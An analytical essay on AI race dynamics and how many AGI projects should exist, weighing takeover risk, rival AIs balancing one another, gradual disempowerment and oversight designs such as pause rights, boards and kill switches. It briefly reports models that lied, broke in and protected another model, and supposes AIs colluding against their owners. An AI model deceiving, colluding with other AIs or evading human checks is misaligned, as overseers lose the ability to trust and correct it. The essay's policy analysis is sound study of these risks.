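Knowing how close rivals are raises the risk, because a leader that sees one close behind has a clear reason to cut corners. This counts against Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal that companies report how well their best internal AI systems perform, but not against publishing ways to make AI safer, which the model does not include.

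More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues still think that merging teams usually helps. However, their model favours monopolies, because in it a team with no competitors takes every precaution and never has an accident.

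An experiment with human players supports part of this picture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk. Players made unsafe choices because they were behind, and a race between many developers always has some that are behind.

A newer model suggests that the rules developers compete under matter more than the number of developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much of their computing power goes into making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about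 4%. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not forecasts, but the comparison shows how much extra time could reduce the risk if safety research continued throughout.

More developers make each one race harder in Gan's model too. But the model divides a fixed amount of danger among them, so a sixth project adds no risk merely by existing. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

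Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published every advance in capability, because nobody could gain a lead and so nobody would have a reason to rush. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose result concerns developers who learn that a rival is ahead but don't get the advances that put it ahead. Real companies, however, publish late and leave things out, and foreign developers outside the arrangement could use the published work to catch up.

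### The case for several builders

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider whether the US government should merge the country's AGI projects or close all but the leading one. They tentatively conclude that it should not, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power.

Competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose a developer's misconduct. Without them, a project could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its AI. It would also have less reason to sell its best model, since customers could not go elsewhere. It would probably work closely with the president. A government could write rules to replace the pressure of competition, but it could also repeal them. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

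Competition can also improve safety if customers can recognise a safer product or companies publish safety research to look responsible. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which was possible only because at least two developers had strong models.

A single project would also raise the stakes of winning. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American model or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. On the other hand, pooling all American chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause. But if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to accept a pause when it was most needed.

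Having only one project could also make security better or worse. A government could protect one project better than several, but spies would try harder to get into it. Scher compares one project that has a 50% chance of being robbed by hackers with three that each have a 33% chance. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 70%. Three projects would be safer than one only if the chance for each fell below about 21%.

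Davidson and Hadshar would rather limit how far the leader can get ahead. For example, the leader could be required to sell its competitors any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has recently grown about thirtyfold a year. At that rate the rule would allow a lead of roughly eight months, which is longer than today's gaps. In an intelligence explosion, the permitted lead might shrink to a few weeks, at the time when a lead was most dangerous. The rule would also give several organisations models that were nearly as dangerous as the best.

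Their conclusion depends on how they rank the risks. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Paul Christiano, who compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, would have more reason to accept some concentration of power if it bought time. One commenter on the LessWrong edition of the essay thought that bureaucracy would make a single project very slow, which would hurt a country trying to win a race but help anyone who wanted more time for alignment. Another feared that the US government would choose someone careless to run the project, leaving no careful competitor.

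### One careless developer or one careful one

Scher and Davidson argued in the comments about whether one bad project ruins things for everyone or one good project rescues them. Davidson named three things that a single responsible developer could do:

- find a method that aligns even very capable AI, and share it;
- produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power;
- show that safe development can also be profitable.

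Scher thought these would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if they happened. But he doubted that a company would give a valuable method to its competitors. If the evidence persuaded the government to restrict the other companies, he would call that centralisation anyway. Davidson uses "centralisation" only when a single project trains all the most advanced models, so he would still count several companies under strict common rules as decentralised.

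The same numbers can support either side. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 40% chance of solving alignment. If one success is enough for everyone, the chance of a good outcome is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

If all five have to succeed, it is

0.4⁵ = 1%

A single project has a 40% chance in both cases. Having several developers is therefore much better if the first to succeed shares its method and the others wait for it, and much worse if the others do not wait.

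Davidson thought that one good developer could probably rescue the situation then and for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. Later events give some support to each side. Anthropic published detailed accounts of break-ins by its own models, which other developers can learn from. But Anthropic and OpenAI paused only some of their training in 2026.

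When they returned to the subject later, both had become less optimistic about customers, because companies had released models that plainly lied and people had used them anyway for their capabilities. Davidson had also grown more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

### Whether several AGIs would balance one another

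Philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein give a reason to prefer several superintelligences even if alignment usually fails. If each has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single one would give people a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but in a large population about a tenth would be on their side. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. The danger is a long war between the AIs, with people as civilian casualties.

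Their argument depends on a balance that may not last. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading AI prepares an attack while the second prepares a defence. The attack takes A days, the defence takes D days, and the second AI starts L days later. The leader wins if

A < L + D

With a lag of 90 days, an attack that takes 60 days always succeeds, because it ends before the defender has started. An attack that takes 150 days fails if the defence takes less than 60. If a new discovery then cuts the attack from 150 days to 80, the defender loses, even though its rival's lead is still 90 days. The model leaves out bargaining, and in it the defender can start preparing only once its own AI is ready. Governments that strengthened their networks in advance, perhaps with help from slightly older AI, would have a better chance.

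AGIs might also refuse to keep one another in check. Anthropic has published experiments in which leading models appeared to protect another model, and superintelligences with different owners might gain more from a deal with each other than from fighting for their owners. Such a deal could prevent a war but leave people out of the settlement. A small state can offer a coalition soldiers or ports, but it is hard to see what people could offer AIs that no longer needed them.

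The AI researcher Beren Millidge nevertheless thinks a world of many AIs is more likely. To pull away from the rest, one AI would have to double its capability in much less time than its lead over the next competitor. Training a new model often takes three to six months, so a leader only a few months ahead would complete very few rounds of improvement before the others began their own. It could go faster if it found ways to improve without training a new model each time. Its competitors would also see the danger and unite, as people do in multiplayer strategy games when one player gets too strong.

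Whether the rivals could win depends on how far ahead the leader is. If capability doubles once a year, a leader with a three-month lead would be 1.19 times as capable as each rival, and two rivals could match it if their capabilities added up. If capability doubles every month, the same lead would make the leader eight times as capable, and matching it would take eight rivals. In practice, capabilities may not add up, because eight AIs that each fail to find a security flaw may also fail when they work together.

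Millidge thinks the great advantage of a world of many AIs is that people can learn from a failed attempt at alignment and try again. He worries that competition will gradually favour the AIs that devote the fewest resources to human welfare. He also notes that measures that prevent a misaligned AI from taking over prevent an aligned one from stopping its misaligned rivals.

### Losing influence with no victor

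If competition does favour AIs that neglect people, humans could lose control of the future without anyone defeating them. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. A company that has people check every decision loses customers to one that doesn't. As AI replaces workers, people have less money to spend, so businesses cater to them less. Companies can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

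People might not notice for a long time, because they could be getting richer. Suppose they receive 60% of all income, and their income grows by 5% a year while all other income grows by 30%. After ten years they are 63% richer, but their share has fallen to 15%. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AIs eventually outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in a very wealthy economy.

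Making each AI obey its owner would not prevent this, because an obedient AI would help a company replace its staff and lobby for lower taxes. Having several developers would not prevent it either, and could speed it up by increasing competition. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a financial crisis could interrupt it, and voters could impose heavy taxes on AI companies while voters still had the power. But they would have to act before they had obviously lost anything, and a country that acted alone might fall behind others. A dominant government would be better placed to act than many competing ones, provided it still cared what its people wanted.

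### A joint project under several governments

In a joint project, several governments would build AGI together, each with some control over it, to try to avoid both a race and a single ruler.

The most detailed safety proposals are for a purely American version. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should take over AGI development, but suggests how to make it less dangerous if it does:

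| Safety feature | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous abilities quickly. An employee who objects to a decision can have someone else argue the case, to stay anonymous. |
| Pauses | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. |
| Board | Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to block training and wider use of a model. |
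| Audit and risk monitoring | A team separate from those who manage the risks estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. |
| Geopolitics division | Officials track foreign projects and plan for theft, threats of war and attempts by insiders to seize power. |
| Verification | Researchers develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, perhaps with devices built into chips. |
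| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do without human approval. |

Other industries already use some of these methods. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The American nuclear regulator has a three-person panel review technical objections from its staff. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board would have to approve each new stage by a supermajority, after the developers had shown that it was safe. If they could not, the project would stop, which she thinks is likely to happen at some point.

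These rules are better suited to preventing accidents than to restraining a president. The president's power to halt training would be useful in a crisis, but the board would get its authority from the same government that the AGI might make more powerful, and a president who ignored Congress could also ignore the board.

Foreign partners would be harder to ignore if they had real control, for instance over kill switches in the project's data centres. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the pros and cons of a project shared between countries. In a related interview, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discusses treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, like the Intelsat satellites, instead of as a weapon or a science project. That might reassure outsiders, though they would still know that the members could use AGI as a weapon.

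Such a coalition would probably exclude China, so there would still be at least two projects. If each carried a 5% risk, the total risk would be 9.8% instead of 22.6%, provided that competition did not make both less careful. A commenter on the LessWrong edition asked why there should not be one project for the whole world. Another replied that spies would take its discoveries home, and that governments might put more effort into their own secret projects than into the shared one.

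Whether a joint project would spread power depends on the alternative. It would give more governments a say than a purely American project. But if it replaced the three leading American companies, it would remove the competitors that can now test one another's models, and give the strongest AI to governments that already have armies. To people outside the coalition, it could look much like the de facto world government that Forethought thinks the first AGI project might become.

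Davidson and Hadshar suggest reducing this danger by separating the building of AI from its use. The central project would do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The project could not sell anything, lobby politicians or use its AI for its own purposes. It would still have the strongest model before anyone else, so someone outside the project would have to check how its staff used that model.
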